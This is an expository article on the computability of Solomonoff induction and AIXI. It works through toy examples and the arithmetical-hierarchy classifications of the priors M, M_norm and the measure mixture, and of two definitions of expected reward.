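# Computing optimal actions from Solomonoff induction: oracle strength and number of queries

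## Prediction, action and degrees of uncomputability

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It considers every program that could have produced the symbols so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and derives its forecast from the weighted total. If the sequence comes from a computable source, the forecasts converge on the true probabilities. No program can compute these forecasts exactly, so theorists treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal against which they can measure real methods of learning. AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends this ideal to behaviour by using a version of Solomonoff's forecasts to find the action with the highest expected reward.

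Suppose an agent had a perfect universal predictor that returned Solomonoff's probabilities instantly and without error. To act well, the agent would still have to forecast the results of actions it may never take, add up rewards over a future that may have no end, and pick the largest of several totals, some of which may be equal.

### The Solomonoff prior

Take a universal Turing machine, meaning one that can simulate every other, and make it monotone: it reads its input in one direction, writes its output in one direction, and never erases a symbol it has written. Supply the input by tossing a fair coin. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that this machine prints a string beginning with x. A program p that is |p| bits long comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

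M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum is over the programs that Hutter (2007) calls minimal in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. A program is minimal if the machine must read its last bit to finish printing x, so longer inputs that begin with the same program are not counted separately.

A toy machine with four kinds of input illustrates the arithmetic. It is far from universal, but it can substitute for a universal machine on short strings.

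| Input starts with | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | a copy of every further input bit |
| 10 | 010101… for ever |
| 110 | 01, then nothing more |
| 111 | nothing at all |

Three programs print a string beginning with 01. The program 001 copies 01 to the output and contributes 1/8, 10 contributes 1/4, and 110 contributes 1/8, so M(01) = 1/2. Two programs, 0010 and 10, print a string beginning with 010, so M(010) = 5/16. Only 0011 prints one beginning with 011, so M(011) = 1/16. The two continuations add up to 3/8, which is 1/8 less than M(01), because the program 110 prints nothing after 01.

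This is why M is a semimeasure rather than an ordinary probability distribution. In a semimeasure, the probabilities of a string's continuations may sum to less than the probability of the string itself, and the shortfall is the probability that the sequence stops there. After 01, the toy machine's forecast is 5/8 for a 0, 1/8 for a 1 and 1/4 for no further symbol. Solomonoff rescaled the forecasts for the next symbol to sum to one, which gives 5/6 and 1/6 here and keeps their ratio. The shortfall causes little difficulty in the toy case because the table lists which programs stop printing. No such table exists for a universal machine, because no general test can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps is stuck in a loop or about to print the next symbol.

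One can still approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never decreases and converges to M(x). Functions that can be approximated this way are called lower semicomputable. But the procedure never gives an upper bound on how much the total will still increase.

Hutter's paper gives a short argument for why this sum predicts well, at least for a sequence that some program prints without end. If M gives the correct next bit probability a, the squared error (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. The product of these probabilities along the sequence is M of the sequence, so adding the logarithms shows that the total squared error is at most −½ ln M of the sequence. If the shortest program that prints the sequence has length K, that program alone contributes 2^(−K) to M of the sequence, so the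 total squared error over infinite time is at most ½ K ln 2. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, this bound is about 347. Each bit that occurs after M gave it a probability below ½ adds more than ¼ to the total, so fewer than 1,400 such bits can occur. Solomonoff proved a similar bound, in expectation, for sequences that come from a computable random source.

### Histories, policies and the horizon

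Prediction involves one stream of symbols, whereas an agent deals with two. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor or a goal-checking module supplies the reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy maps each history to the next action.

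The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, which can be infinite over an endless future. The usual solution is to weight the reward at each step t by a discount function γ(t), whose values are non-negative and have a finite sum. Let Γ(t) be the total weight of all steps from t onwards. The value of a policy after a history is the expected discounted reward still to come, divided by Γ(t). If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the value. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that tasks without a fixed end have no uniquely right way to trade early rewards against late ones, so the weights have to be chosen.

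Discounting also makes the future negligible beyond some point, called the effective horizon. Leike defines it as the smallest number of steps k for which Γ(t+k)/Γ(t) is at most ε. An agent that ignores everything beyond it misjudges the value of a policy by no more than ε. With geometric weights, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the horizon is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For ε = 0.01, this is 44 steps when γ is 0.9 and 459 steps when γ is 0.99, whatever the agent's age. With γ(t) = 1/t², however, the horizon grows with age. For ε = 0.01 it is about 99t, so an agent at step 100 has to look some 9,900 steps ahead. A fixed lifetime is also a special case of discounting, in which every step up to the last has the same weight and later steps have zero weight.

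### The universal mixture and AIXI

To use Solomonoff's idea, the agent needs probabilities for percepts that depend on its actions. An environment ν assigns a probability to each string of percepts, given a string of actions, and the percept at one step cannot depend on actions at later steps. It assigns no probability to the actions themselves, because the agent chooses them. Like M, an environment may be a semimeasure, which allows for interactions that end.

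The universal mixture ξ combines all lower semicomputable environments of this kind:

ξ(percepts given actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts given actions).

Each weight w(ν) is positive, and the weights sum to at most one. Hutter's paper also gives an equivalent formulation that is closer to M. Coin tosses determine the bits of a program q that reads actions and prints percepts, and 2^(−|q|) is summed over every q whose outputs in response to the actions match the given percepts.

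AIXI is the agent that chooses the actions of greatest expected reward under ξ. It finds them, in principle, by working through a tree of possible futures. At each point where a percept arrives, it takes the average over percepts, weighted by ξ. At each point where it must act, it takes the maximum over actions. The two operations alternate down to the last step that matters:

value of a history = max over actions of Σ over percepts of probability × (reward + value of the longer history).

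A two-step example shows the effect of the alternation. The agent has two actions, A and B, and each percept is a reward of 0 or 1. The mixture contains two environments instead of all computable ones. In both, A gives a reward of 1 half the time. B always gives 1 in the first environment, which has weight 0.4, and always gives 0 in the second, which has weight 0.6. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent's life ends after the second one.

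The calculation starts from the end of the tree. The table lists the expected rewards at the second step for each thing that can happen at the first.

| First step | A next | B next | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A, reward 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B, reward 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B, reward 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At the first step, choosing A yields 0.5 on average and leaves a position worth 0.5, for a total of 1.0. With probability 0.4, choosing B yields 1 and leaves a position worth 1. With probability 0.6, it yields nothing and leaves a position worth 0.5. The expected total for B is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the agent chooses B. It gives up 0.1 in expected immediate reward to find out which environment it is in, without needing a separate rule for exploration. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AIXI in general, where an exploratory action gets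 a high value whenever its information is likely to increase later reward.

This works only if the maximum is inside the average. If the agent had to commit to two actions in advance, its best choice would be A twice, with a value of 1.0. Only a policy, which lets the second action depend on the first percept, reaches 1.1. The agent therefore needs probabilities for every branch, including those it will never visit, not just a prediction of the most likely path.

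A different difficulty appears if the second reward in the example counts only γ times as much as the first. Opening with A is then worth 0.5 + 0.5γ, and opening with B is worth 0.4 + 0.7γ (leaving out the normalising factor, which is the same for both). B is better when γ is above one half, and A is better when it is below. At exactly one half both are worth 0.75, so either action is optimal. But an agent that has only endlessly improving approximations to the two values may wait forever to see which is larger.

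AIXI's optimality is relative to its weights. Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all the environments with those weights, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

### Ranking uncomputable problems

Hutter's agent and the predictor inside it are both uncomputable, but problems can be uncomputable to different degrees. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how many alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all" one must put in front of a relation that a program can check, such as "this program has stopped within k steps". A problem stated with n blocks is in Σ⁰ₙ if the first block is "there is" and in Π⁰ₙ if it is "for all". A problem is in Δ⁰ₙ if one can state it in both forms, and Δ⁰₁ contains exactly the problems that an ordinary program can decide.

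| Level | Question about a program | The question in quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Σ⁰₁ | Does it halt? | There is a number of steps within which it stops. |
| Π⁰₁ | Does it run for ever? | For every number of steps, it is still running. |
| Δ⁰₂ | It prints guesses, 0 or 1, that are certain to settle. Is their limit 1? | There is a point after which all guesses are 1. Equivalently, for every point there is a later guess of 1. |
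| Π⁰₂ | Does it halt on every input? | For every input there is a number of steps within which it stops. |

The Δ⁰₂ example depends on the promise that the guesses eventually stop changing. Without it, the two phrasings are not equivalent, because a sequence that alternates forever between 0 and 1 has a later 1 after every point but no limit. Whether the limit exists and is 1 is then a Σ⁰₂ question.

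The hierarchy also applies to numerical functions such as M. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, classify a function f by how hard it is to determine whether f(x) exceeds a given rational number q. For a lower semicomputable function, this question is Σ⁰₁, because a program can compute increasing estimates of f(x) and halt when one exceeds q, but it will run forever if none does.

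A function is limit computable, at level Δ⁰₂, if it has an anytime algorithm, which outputs a sequence of estimates that converge to the right answer. One can stop the algorithm at any time and use its latest estimate, but the output doesn't show how far off that estimate is. The halting problem has an anytime algorithm that runs the given program, answers "it never halts" while the program is running, and switches to "it halts" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but if the program never halts, the output never shows that the answer is final.

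Leike and Hutter propose limit computability as a minimum requirement for any ideal of a perfect agent, on the grounds that an ordinary machine cannot even approximate anything less computable. This requirement seems reasonable but weak, because it sets no limit on running time. An algorithm whose estimates become useful only after 10¹⁰⁰ steps would still meet it.

Problems above Δ⁰₂ cannot be computed without an oracle, even in the limit. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. It makes the Δ⁰₂ question in the table decidable. One can ask the oracle whether a search for a later guess that differs from the first would ever succeed, then repeat this for the second guess and so on. The promise ensures that one of these searches will fail, and the guess being tested is then the limit.

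The oracle is less useful for the Π⁰₂ question. It lets one check a program input by input, and this check eventually finds an input on which the program fails to halt, if there is one, but otherwise never ends. Deciding the question requires a second, stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that may themselves consult the first. A single query to the second oracle, asking whether the input-by-input check ever finds a failure, is then enough.

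Post's theorem generalizes this pattern. A problem is in Σ⁰ₙ exactly when a machine with an oracle for the hardest problems in Σ⁰ₙ₋₁ can list all its "yes" cases. Each extra quantifier block therefore requires an oracle one step stronger.

### Two costs

Post's theorem classifies problems by the strength of the oracle needed to solve them, regardless of how often the machine queries it. For an agent with a predictor, the number of queries is a separate computational burden. A problem can rank very differently on the two measures. Leike and Hutter mention chess as a problem that becomes trivial with unlimited computing power, since a program can expand the whole game tree. Perfect play is therefore at the bottom of the hierarchy and needs no oracle, but the tree is too large to expand in practice. By contrast, deciding whether a given program halts on every input takes only one query, but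 to a very strong oracle.

Planning with a universal predictor can require both a stronger oracle and many more queries. Exact choice needs the stronger oracle because the agent must recognise ties between values that it can only approximate. The number of queries can grow because a plain search covers every complete future. The two-step example has 16 of these. With the same two actions and two percepts, there are about a million over ten steps and about 10²⁷⁶ over the 459 steps that γ = 0.99 calls for. A strong enough oracle can reduce the number of queries by answering a question about an entire search in one query, as the second oracle did for the endless check of inputs. A predictor that returns only probabilities of strings does not directly allow this, so the number of queries depends on what kind of question the device accepts.

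## How uncomputable Solomonoff prediction is

An agent that plans with Solomonoff's forecasts inherits their uncomputability. The Solomonoff prior M, which gives the probabilities of whole strings, is at Σ⁰₁, the first level above the computable. A forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and this ratio is harder to compute than M. Some methods of turning M into an ordinary probability distribution raise the level further.

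### Approximating M from below

The procedure that approximates M(x) from below works in stages. At stage k, it runs the universal machine for k steps on every input of up to k bits. The first time the machine finishes printing x after reading exactly the bits of a program p, the procedure adds 2^(−|p|) to the total. A stuck program uses only k steps at stage k, so it doesn't block the others.

The total after stage k, written φ(x, k), never decreases, because the machine can't erase a printed symbol. It converges to M(x), because each program that prints x does so after finitely many steps. Leike and Hutter (2015) start from this procedure in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* and work out the exact level of M and of three variants.

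### Why no program computes M

Suppose some program could compute M. A second program could then use it to build a sequence bit by bit, always choosing the bit with the smaller probability under M. The probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions add up to at most the probability of the string, so each choice at least halves the probability. After t bits, the sequence so far has probability at most 2^(−t) under M.

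But the second program computes this sequence. If that program is K bits long, it contributes 2^(−K) to M of every initial segment. M of the first t bits would then be at least 2^(−K) and at most 2^(−t), which is impossible once t exceeds K. If the program for M and the loop around it take 1,000 bits together, the contradiction appears at bit 1,001.

The argument also works with estimates of the two probabilities that have a guaranteed margin of error. When the probabilities are very close, the second program can refine its estimates until it finds a bit that certainly has less than 60% of the remaining probability. The upper bound becomes 0.6^t, and the contradiction appears at bit 1,357. So no program can provide such estimates for M either.

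Hilary Putnam published the original form of this argument in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise inductive reasoning. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents it as a conflict between two reasonable demands. A universal method of prediction should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both, because for every computable predictor, some computable sequence contradicts its predictions at every step.

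Allowing more powerful predictors doesn't remove the conflict. If a predictor uses a halting oracle, another program with the same oracle can build a sequence that makes it fail by contradicting its predictions. Sterkenburg notes that versions of the argument work at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

M avoids the problem for string probabilities by belonging to a wider class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures. No program can list all the computable probability measures, in which the probabilities of a string's one-symbol continuations add up exactly to the probability of the string, because no program can determine which machines will keep printing. But every monotone machine defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, even if it gets stuck, and a program can list all the machines. The wider class therefore has a universal member, M: for every other member, M is at least some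 fixed positive multiple of it.

### From probabilities to forecasts

The probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x). We can estimate this by φ(xy, k)/φ(x, k). Both terms rise with k, but their ratio can rise or fall. A new program for xy may raise it, and a new program that prints x followed by something else, or by nothing, lowers it.

The toy machine from the previous section shows this. Suppose its four relevant programs appear in the order below, and we want the probability of a 0 after 01.

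| Program found | Estimate of M(01) | Estimate of M(010) | Forecast of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 110 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 001 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0010 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 5/8 |

The last forecast, 5/8, is correct. The second was off by 1/24 and the third by 1/8, so the additional computation between them made the forecast worse.

The quotients still converge to the right value because M(x) is never zero, since every finite string has some program that prints it. Forecasts from M are therefore limit computable.

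M's conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. If they were, a program could confirm every case where M gives a 1 probability above one half, because the rising estimate would eventually pass one half and never drop back. The program could then consider longer and longer runs of 1s until it found one after which M gives another 1 probability above one half. Such a run always exists, because any finite string followed by endless 1s is computable, and M learns it. The program prints that run followed by a 0, then repeats the search from there, forever. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half. This contradicts the error bound in the previous section, which allows fewer than 1,400 such failures on a sequence with a 1,000-bit program.

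Leike and Hutter's earlier proof is longer but reveals a weakness in M. The proof relies on a theorem that, for some sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it, M never reliably assigns the repeated bits a probability near 1. These sequences are not computable, so they don't contradict the guarantee that M learns to predict all computable ones.

We can define a second predictor that uses M's forecasts for the odd-numbered bits and predicts each repetition with certainty. If M's forecasts were lower semicomputable, this predictor would belong to the class that M dominates, so M would give every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the second predictor gives it. But the ratio of M's probability to the second predictor's is the product of the probabilities that M gives to the repetitions, which falls to zero on the sequences in the theorem.

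Further arithmetic does not make the problem harder. Leike and Hutter state that sums, differences and products of limit-computable functions are limit computable, as are quotients if the denominator is never zero and logarithms if the argument is always positive. Leike treats each higher level Δ⁰ₙ in the same way, by running approximations of both functions together on a machine with an oracle for the level below. Comparison can be harder, since whether one limit-computable number is greater than another is a Σ⁰₂ question. The two numbers may be equal, and it may never be possible to tell this from their estimates.

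In a short post, *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, Wyeth (2026) announces a paper with Hutter that extends this classification to functions with real inputs, without changing the level of M. According to the discussion under the post, the purpose is to determine which oracle an agent needs for the whole calculation of a value, since M takes a string and returns a real number, and the agent then adds and multiplies such numbers. Also according to the discussion, this purpose doesn't usually require a theory of real inputs, because the operations tend to be lower in the hierarchy than M's forecasts. For real inputs, the paper also assumes extensionality (roughly, that the output depends on the number and not on how one approximates it), though Wyeth is unsure whether this assumption is necessary.

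### Normalisation and the measure mixture

Solomonoff's rescaling of the next-symbol forecasts, repeated at every step, turns M into a probability measure. For a string x followed by a symbol a, this normalised prior is

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / Σ M(xb), summed over all symbols b.

M_norm is limit computable because each quantity used to define it is. It predicts as well as M because it is never smaller than M and so dominates everything that M dominates.

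However, M_norm is no longer lower semicomputable, even for whole strings. The probabilities that a measure gives to all strings of one length add up to 1. If a program could approximate them all from below, it could also approximate the probability of any string x from above, by subtracting its estimates for the other strings of that length from 1. The measure would then be computable, which the adversarial sequence rules out for M_norm just as it does for M.

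Another remedy for M's shortfall is to drop every program that eventually stops printing. The result is the measure mixture M̄, the limit of what remains of x's probability as the continuations get longer:

M̄(x) = lim Σ M(xy), summed over all strings y of length n, as n grows.

M̄ gives the empty string a probability below one, but dividing by that constant yields a proper measure, M̄_norm.

The toy machine shows how the two remedies differ. For the first symbol, M gives 5/8 to a 0, 1/4 to a 1 and 1/8 to no output. Solomonoff's rescaling, M_norm, turns the first two into 5/7 and 2/7. At this step, the measure mixture M̄ also drops the program 110, because it will stop after printing 01. This leaves 1/2 and 1/4, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. M_norm corrects only for probability lost at the current step, whereas M̄ depends on whether each program will ever stop producing output.

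Leike and Hutter's classification shows what this foresight costs.

| Prior | Probability of a string | Probability of a continuation |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ⁰₁, not Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ |
| M_norm | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ | Δ⁰₂, not Σ⁰₁ or Π⁰₁ |
| M̄ | Π⁰₂, not Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ |
| M̄_norm | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ | Δ⁰₃, not Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ |

The right-hand column matters most to a predictor. Solomonoff's rescaling doesn't raise the forecasts' level of uncomputability, but if the stuck programs are removed, no anytime algorithm can converge to the forecasts.

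M̄ is in Π⁰₂ because the sums in its definition can only shrink as n grows. To show that M̄(x) reaches a threshold, one must show that for every n and every margin, there is a stage at which the estimated sum is within that margin of the threshold or above it. This condition has the Π⁰₂ form, a "for all" followed by a "there is".

The proof that M̄ can't be any lower in the arithmetical hierarchy reduces a Π⁰₂ problem that is not in Δ⁰₂, such as whether program number n halts on every input, to whether another program prints forever. For each n, that other program, pₙ, prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program n on each input in turn, printing a 0 after each run that halts. If a run never halts, pₙ gets stuck on it and prints nothing more, so pₙ prints forever exactly when program n halts on every input.

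Next, construct a universal machine in which these programs have known weights:

- An input that starts with n + 1 ones and a zero runs pₙ, which therefore has weight 2^(−n−2).
- An input that starts with 00 runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine.
- An input that starts with 01 does the same but flips every bit of the output.

Because of the flipping, the ordinary programs contribute equally to M̄ of any string and M̄ of its mirror image. For the string of n + 1 ones and a zero, any difference between these two values must therefore come from pₙ. The difference is 2^(−n−2) if pₙ prints forever and zero if it gets stuck.

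For n = 3, the difference is either 1/32 or 0. If M̄ were limit computable, one could subtract the current estimates of the two values and guess "prints for ever" whenever the result was above 1/64. The guesses would eventually settle on the right answer. The same method would work for every other n, so the problem would be in Δ⁰₂. A similar argument applies to M̄_norm, which differs from M̄ only by a constant factor.

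These lower bounds for M̄ and M̄_norm have been proved only for universal machines built in this way. Leike and Hutter leave open whether some other universal machine has an easier measure mixture. The bounds for M and M_norm, and the upper bounds in all four rows, hold for every universal machine. The obstacle extends beyond this construction and also affects value functions that count only endless futures.

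### A limit-computable mixture of measures

Like the measure mixture, a weighted sum of all computable probability measures avoids semimeasures. Sterkenburg points out that this simpler mixture also learns every computable pattern. It assumes only that the data come from a computable measure, and it seems a more natural choice than M if one gives up on computing the predictor anyway. The difficulty is telling which programs define a measure. Hutter and Muchnik conjectured that such a mixture was not even limit computable.

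Wyeth's August 2026 post, *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, describes a version that is. The algorithm takes each program in a list of all programs and treats its outputs as successive estimates of the probabilities of strings. Each estimate confines a probability to an interval. At every stage, the algorithm checks whether the intervals so far shrink as they should and are compatible with some measure, then uses a fixed rule to pick one measure that fits them. If the program produces an inconsistent interval, the algorithm ignores it from then on.

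If a program computes a measure, the algorithm's choices converge to that measure. Otherwise the program gets stuck or breaks a rule, and only finitely many intervals ever count. The choice then stays at a computable measure that fits those intervals. So every program in the list ends up with a computable measure, and every computable measure appears at least once. To get the mixture, one assigns the programs positive weights that add up to 1 and uses the algorithm's current choices as estimates.

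This is compatible with Leike and Hutter's result because the two mixtures treat programs that get stuck differently. M̄ removes the weight of such a program, which requires knowing that it is stuck. Wyeth's mixture keeps that weight and assigns it to some harmless measure. The algorithm's estimates converge, but it gives no error bound because no one can tell when a given program has made its last contribution.

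Wyeth argues that M's lower semicomputability may not be much of an advantage, since the forecasts from both M and the new mixture are only limit computable. The new mixture is a proper probability measure, so an agent based on it would not need to allow for sequences that end. But M's guarantee is broader, since it covers all lower semicomputable semimeasures, not just the computable measures.

According to the post, a mixture of this kind can also converge to the true probabilities on every sequence that is random for a computable measure, which some versions of M fail to do. Hutter and Muchnik proved this for different weights, and Wyeth expects the algorithm to carry over but has not checked the details. The post, which Wyeth worked out with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, has not been peer reviewed, and Wyeth says there is a small chance it contains errors.

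### The missing error bound

Estimates of M are never too high and never get worse, but estimates of a forecast have neither guarantee. No program can calculate, for every string and every margin, how many steps guarantee an estimate within that margin. If one could, we could compute M by running the approximation for that many steps.

A real predictor has to stop computing and commit to a forecast. Sterkenburg argues that this leaves two possibilities. If a program decides when to stop, the predictor as a whole is computable, and Putnam's argument yields a computable pattern that it never learns. If no program can decide when to stop, having an anytime algorithm doesn't help anyone use the predictor.

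The pattern that a computable predictor misses may be unlikely to come up in practice. The program that generates it has to run the predictor at every step, so it takes more computing time than the predictor. A predictor can miss such a pattern, and so not be universal, but still learn every pattern that simpler and faster programs produce.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds a more awkward consequence, which concerns how defenders of M answer two objections. The first objection is that M depends on the choice of universal machine, which critics call arbitrary. Defenders reply that the choice makes no difference in the long run. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so each prior is at least a fixed fraction of the other, and both assign probability zero to the same events. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins (1962) then implies that, with probability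 one, the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give any event, given the data so far, shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The second objection is that M is uncomputable, and defenders reply that one can use a computable approximation.

Neth argues that the second reply undermines the first. Each computable approximation gives probability zero to its own adversarial sequence, but another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The theorem then no longer applies, and the two approximations may never agree.

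For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin. The endless sequence of 0s is adversarial for it, since it always gives the next 0 a probability of one half and gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Suppose a second predictor starts by giving equal probability to coin tossing and to endless 0s. After ten 0s, it gives a probability of 99.9% that all further bits will be 0, and this probability rises with each additional 0. The first predictor's probability for the same event stays at zero.

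Neth cites a general result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that the other gives probability zero, the first also gives positive probability to the two priors moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor, even the coin-tossing predictor, counts as an approximation to M, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on the computation. If we accepted only approximations that rule out the same events, they would converge. But they would all exclude the same computable sequences from the start, which conflicts with the aim of a predictor that can learn any computable pattern.

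The best reply, which Neth considers, is that the agent's actual prior is M and an approximation is only a tool for calculating its values imperfectly. For a fixed string, any two anytime algorithms for the same forecast agree in the limit of unlimited computing time. The disagreements Neth describes arise in a different limit, where the data grow without end and a fixed computable rule determines how long to compute before each forecast.

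Neth accepts that the reply works if an agent can have M as its prior, but doubts that a physical agent can, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior. Whether the doubt is right depends on what it means for an agent to have a prior, which Neth leaves open. Even if it is mistaken, the reply defends M only as an ideal. Someone who builds a predictor still has to choose a universal machine and a stopping rule, and can't rely on further data to cancel the effects of that choice. Sterkenburg adds that the ideal gives little help with the choice, because M's distinctive merit is its universality, which no computable approximation has.

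## Computing the value of an action over a finite or infinite future

An agent ranks its actions by expected reward, which it calculates for each action by combining many forecasts. If the future ends at a known step, this calculation is no more uncomputable than the forecasts. If the future is infinite, the calculation's level of uncomputability depends on how the definition of expected reward treats the probability missing from a semimeasure.

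### Two definitions of expected reward

Let h be a history of t − 1 steps in an environment ν, and let a policy choose the actions from step t onwards. Leike and Hutter compare two formulas for the policy's value. The iterative value function, which Hutter used in 2005 to define AIXI for an infinite future, is

V(h) = 1/Γ(t) · lim Σ ν(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ) · (γ(t)rₜ + … + γ(m)rₘ), as m → ∞.

The recursive value function is

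W(h) = 1/Γ(t) · Σ Σ ν(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ) · γ(m)rₘ, where the outer sum is over m = t, t + 1, and so on.

Here aₖ is the action at step k, and eₖ is the percept, which includes the reward rₖ. The weight γ(k) discounts that reward, and Γ(t) is the total weight of all steps from t onwards. The term ν(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ) is the probability of those percepts after h, given the actions. In V, and in the inner sum of W, Σ covers every possible string of percepts from step t to step m. The value of an action is the highest value of any policy that starts with it. (In his thesis, Leike swaps the letters V and W.)

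W gets its name from an equivalent form that defines the value at one step through the value at the next:

W(h) = 1/Γ(t) · Σ ν(eₜ | h, aₜ) · (γ(t)rₜ + Γ(t+1) · W(h followed by aₜeₜ)), summed over the percepts eₜ.

V multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the probability of reaching step m, then lets m grow. W multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching the step at which the agent receives it. If ν is a probability measure, the interaction never ends and the two values are equal. If ν is only a semimeasure, the interaction may end, and V then excludes every reward from a history that stops, including those the agent has already collected.

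Leike and Hutter illustrate this with two actions. The first, α, pays 1, and then the environment ends. The second, β, pays a small amount ε, and the environment continues forever without paying anything more. With ε = 0.01 and weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the values are:

| First action | V's sum cut off at m = 1 | V's sum cut off at any later m | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
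| β | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

An agent that maximises V therefore chooses β and gets a hundredth of the reward it could have had. Since ε can be any positive number, the loss can be almost total. V is the probability of surviving forever multiplied by the expected reward given survival, so a risk of ending still lowers V. This means V isn't quite a conditional expectation, although Leike and Hutter describe it as conditioning on surviving forever.

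The definition of V comes from game programs, which score complete lines of play up to some depth. V extends this method to random environments and unlimited depth. The definition causes problems only when the total probability can decrease before the line of play is complete.

### Fixed lifetimes and endless futures

For the best policy, V and W are fractions with the same denominator, Γ(t) times the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h. If the agent's lifetime is fixed at m steps, the numerator of V is a finite alternation of maxima over actions and sums over percepts, applied to ν's probability for each complete string of percepts times the total reward on that string. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, so its estimate of the denominator rises, and its estimate of the numerator rises too because no reward is negative. The quotient of the two estimates can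 rise or fall but converges, as a forecast from M does. V is therefore limit computable (Δ⁰₂), and so is W. Fixing the lifetime doesn't repair V's other defect, since V is still zero for α in the example at any lifetime longer than one step.

When the future is infinite, V depends on the limit of these numerators as m grows, and they can fall along the way, as the drop from 0.5 to 0 shows. Leike and Hutter classify V as Π⁰₂ in their Lemma 7. V reaches a threshold q exactly when, for every margin, every estimate of the denominator and every horizon, there is a longer horizon and a stage of the calculation at which the estimated numerator is at least q times that estimate of the denominator, minus the margin. This condition has the Π⁰₂ form, as does the one for the measure mixture M̄. Leike and Hutter's formula leaves out the margin, but this omission matters only if V equals q.

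No anytime algorithm can do better in general. The test from the proof for M̄ runs a program on each input in turn, and it becomes an environment if it gives a reward of 1 after each run that halts. V is then 1 if the program halts on every input and 0 otherwise, so estimates that converged to V would settle the same Π⁰₂ question.

W is much less sensitive than V to distant inputs. Suppose the program halts on the first 20 inputs and gets stuck on the 21st. With the halving weights, W is 1 − 2^(−20), almost the same as if the program had never got stuck, whereas V drops from 1 to 0. An approximation of W can therefore leave distant inputs for later with little error.

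Leike and Hutter's Lemma 21 shows that W is limit computable for every lower semicomputable environment. Extending the horizon by one step adds that step's expected reward to W's numerator without changing the earlier terms. If rewards are non-negative, the numerator never decreases, so a single program can lengthen the horizon and refine the probabilities at the same time, and its estimates converge to the numerator from below. Dividing by the denominator gives a value at Δ⁰₂, the same level as for a fixed lifetime.

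These results assume finite sets of actions and percepts, which keep the tree of futures finite for each horizon. They also assume rewards between 0 and 1 and discount weights with a finite sum, which keep the total reward finite. Together, these conditions guarantee that an optimal policy exists, by a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter (2014). Leike and Hutter require the discount function to be lower semicomputable, while Leike assumes that it is computable. The environment's probabilities for whole strings of percepts must be lower semicomputable. Leike points out that if environments were instead defined by lower semicomputable probabilities for the next percept, their universal mixture would no longer be lower semicomputable.

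W is limit computable even when rewards can be negative, although the proof of Lemma 21 needs them to be non-negative. If all rewards are between −1 and 1, those from step m onwards change W by at most Γ(m)/Γ(t). A machine with a halting oracle can find a horizon m that makes this change as small as required, then compute the value up to that horizon to the same accuracy. Anything such a machine can compute also has an anytime algorithm. The argument doesn't work for V, because an ending after step m also cancels the rewards before it.

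If the environment is a computable probability measure and the discount function is computable, a program without an oracle can calculate the value to any accuracy by ignoring rewards beyond the effective horizon. The universal mixture ξ is not a measure, so the choice between V and W matters for AIXI.

### Death or ignorance

Whether W is the right definition depends on what the missing probability means. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying at that step, since an agent that receives no further percept can take no further action. They prove that W does not change if the missing probability is assigned to entering an extra state where the reward is always 0.

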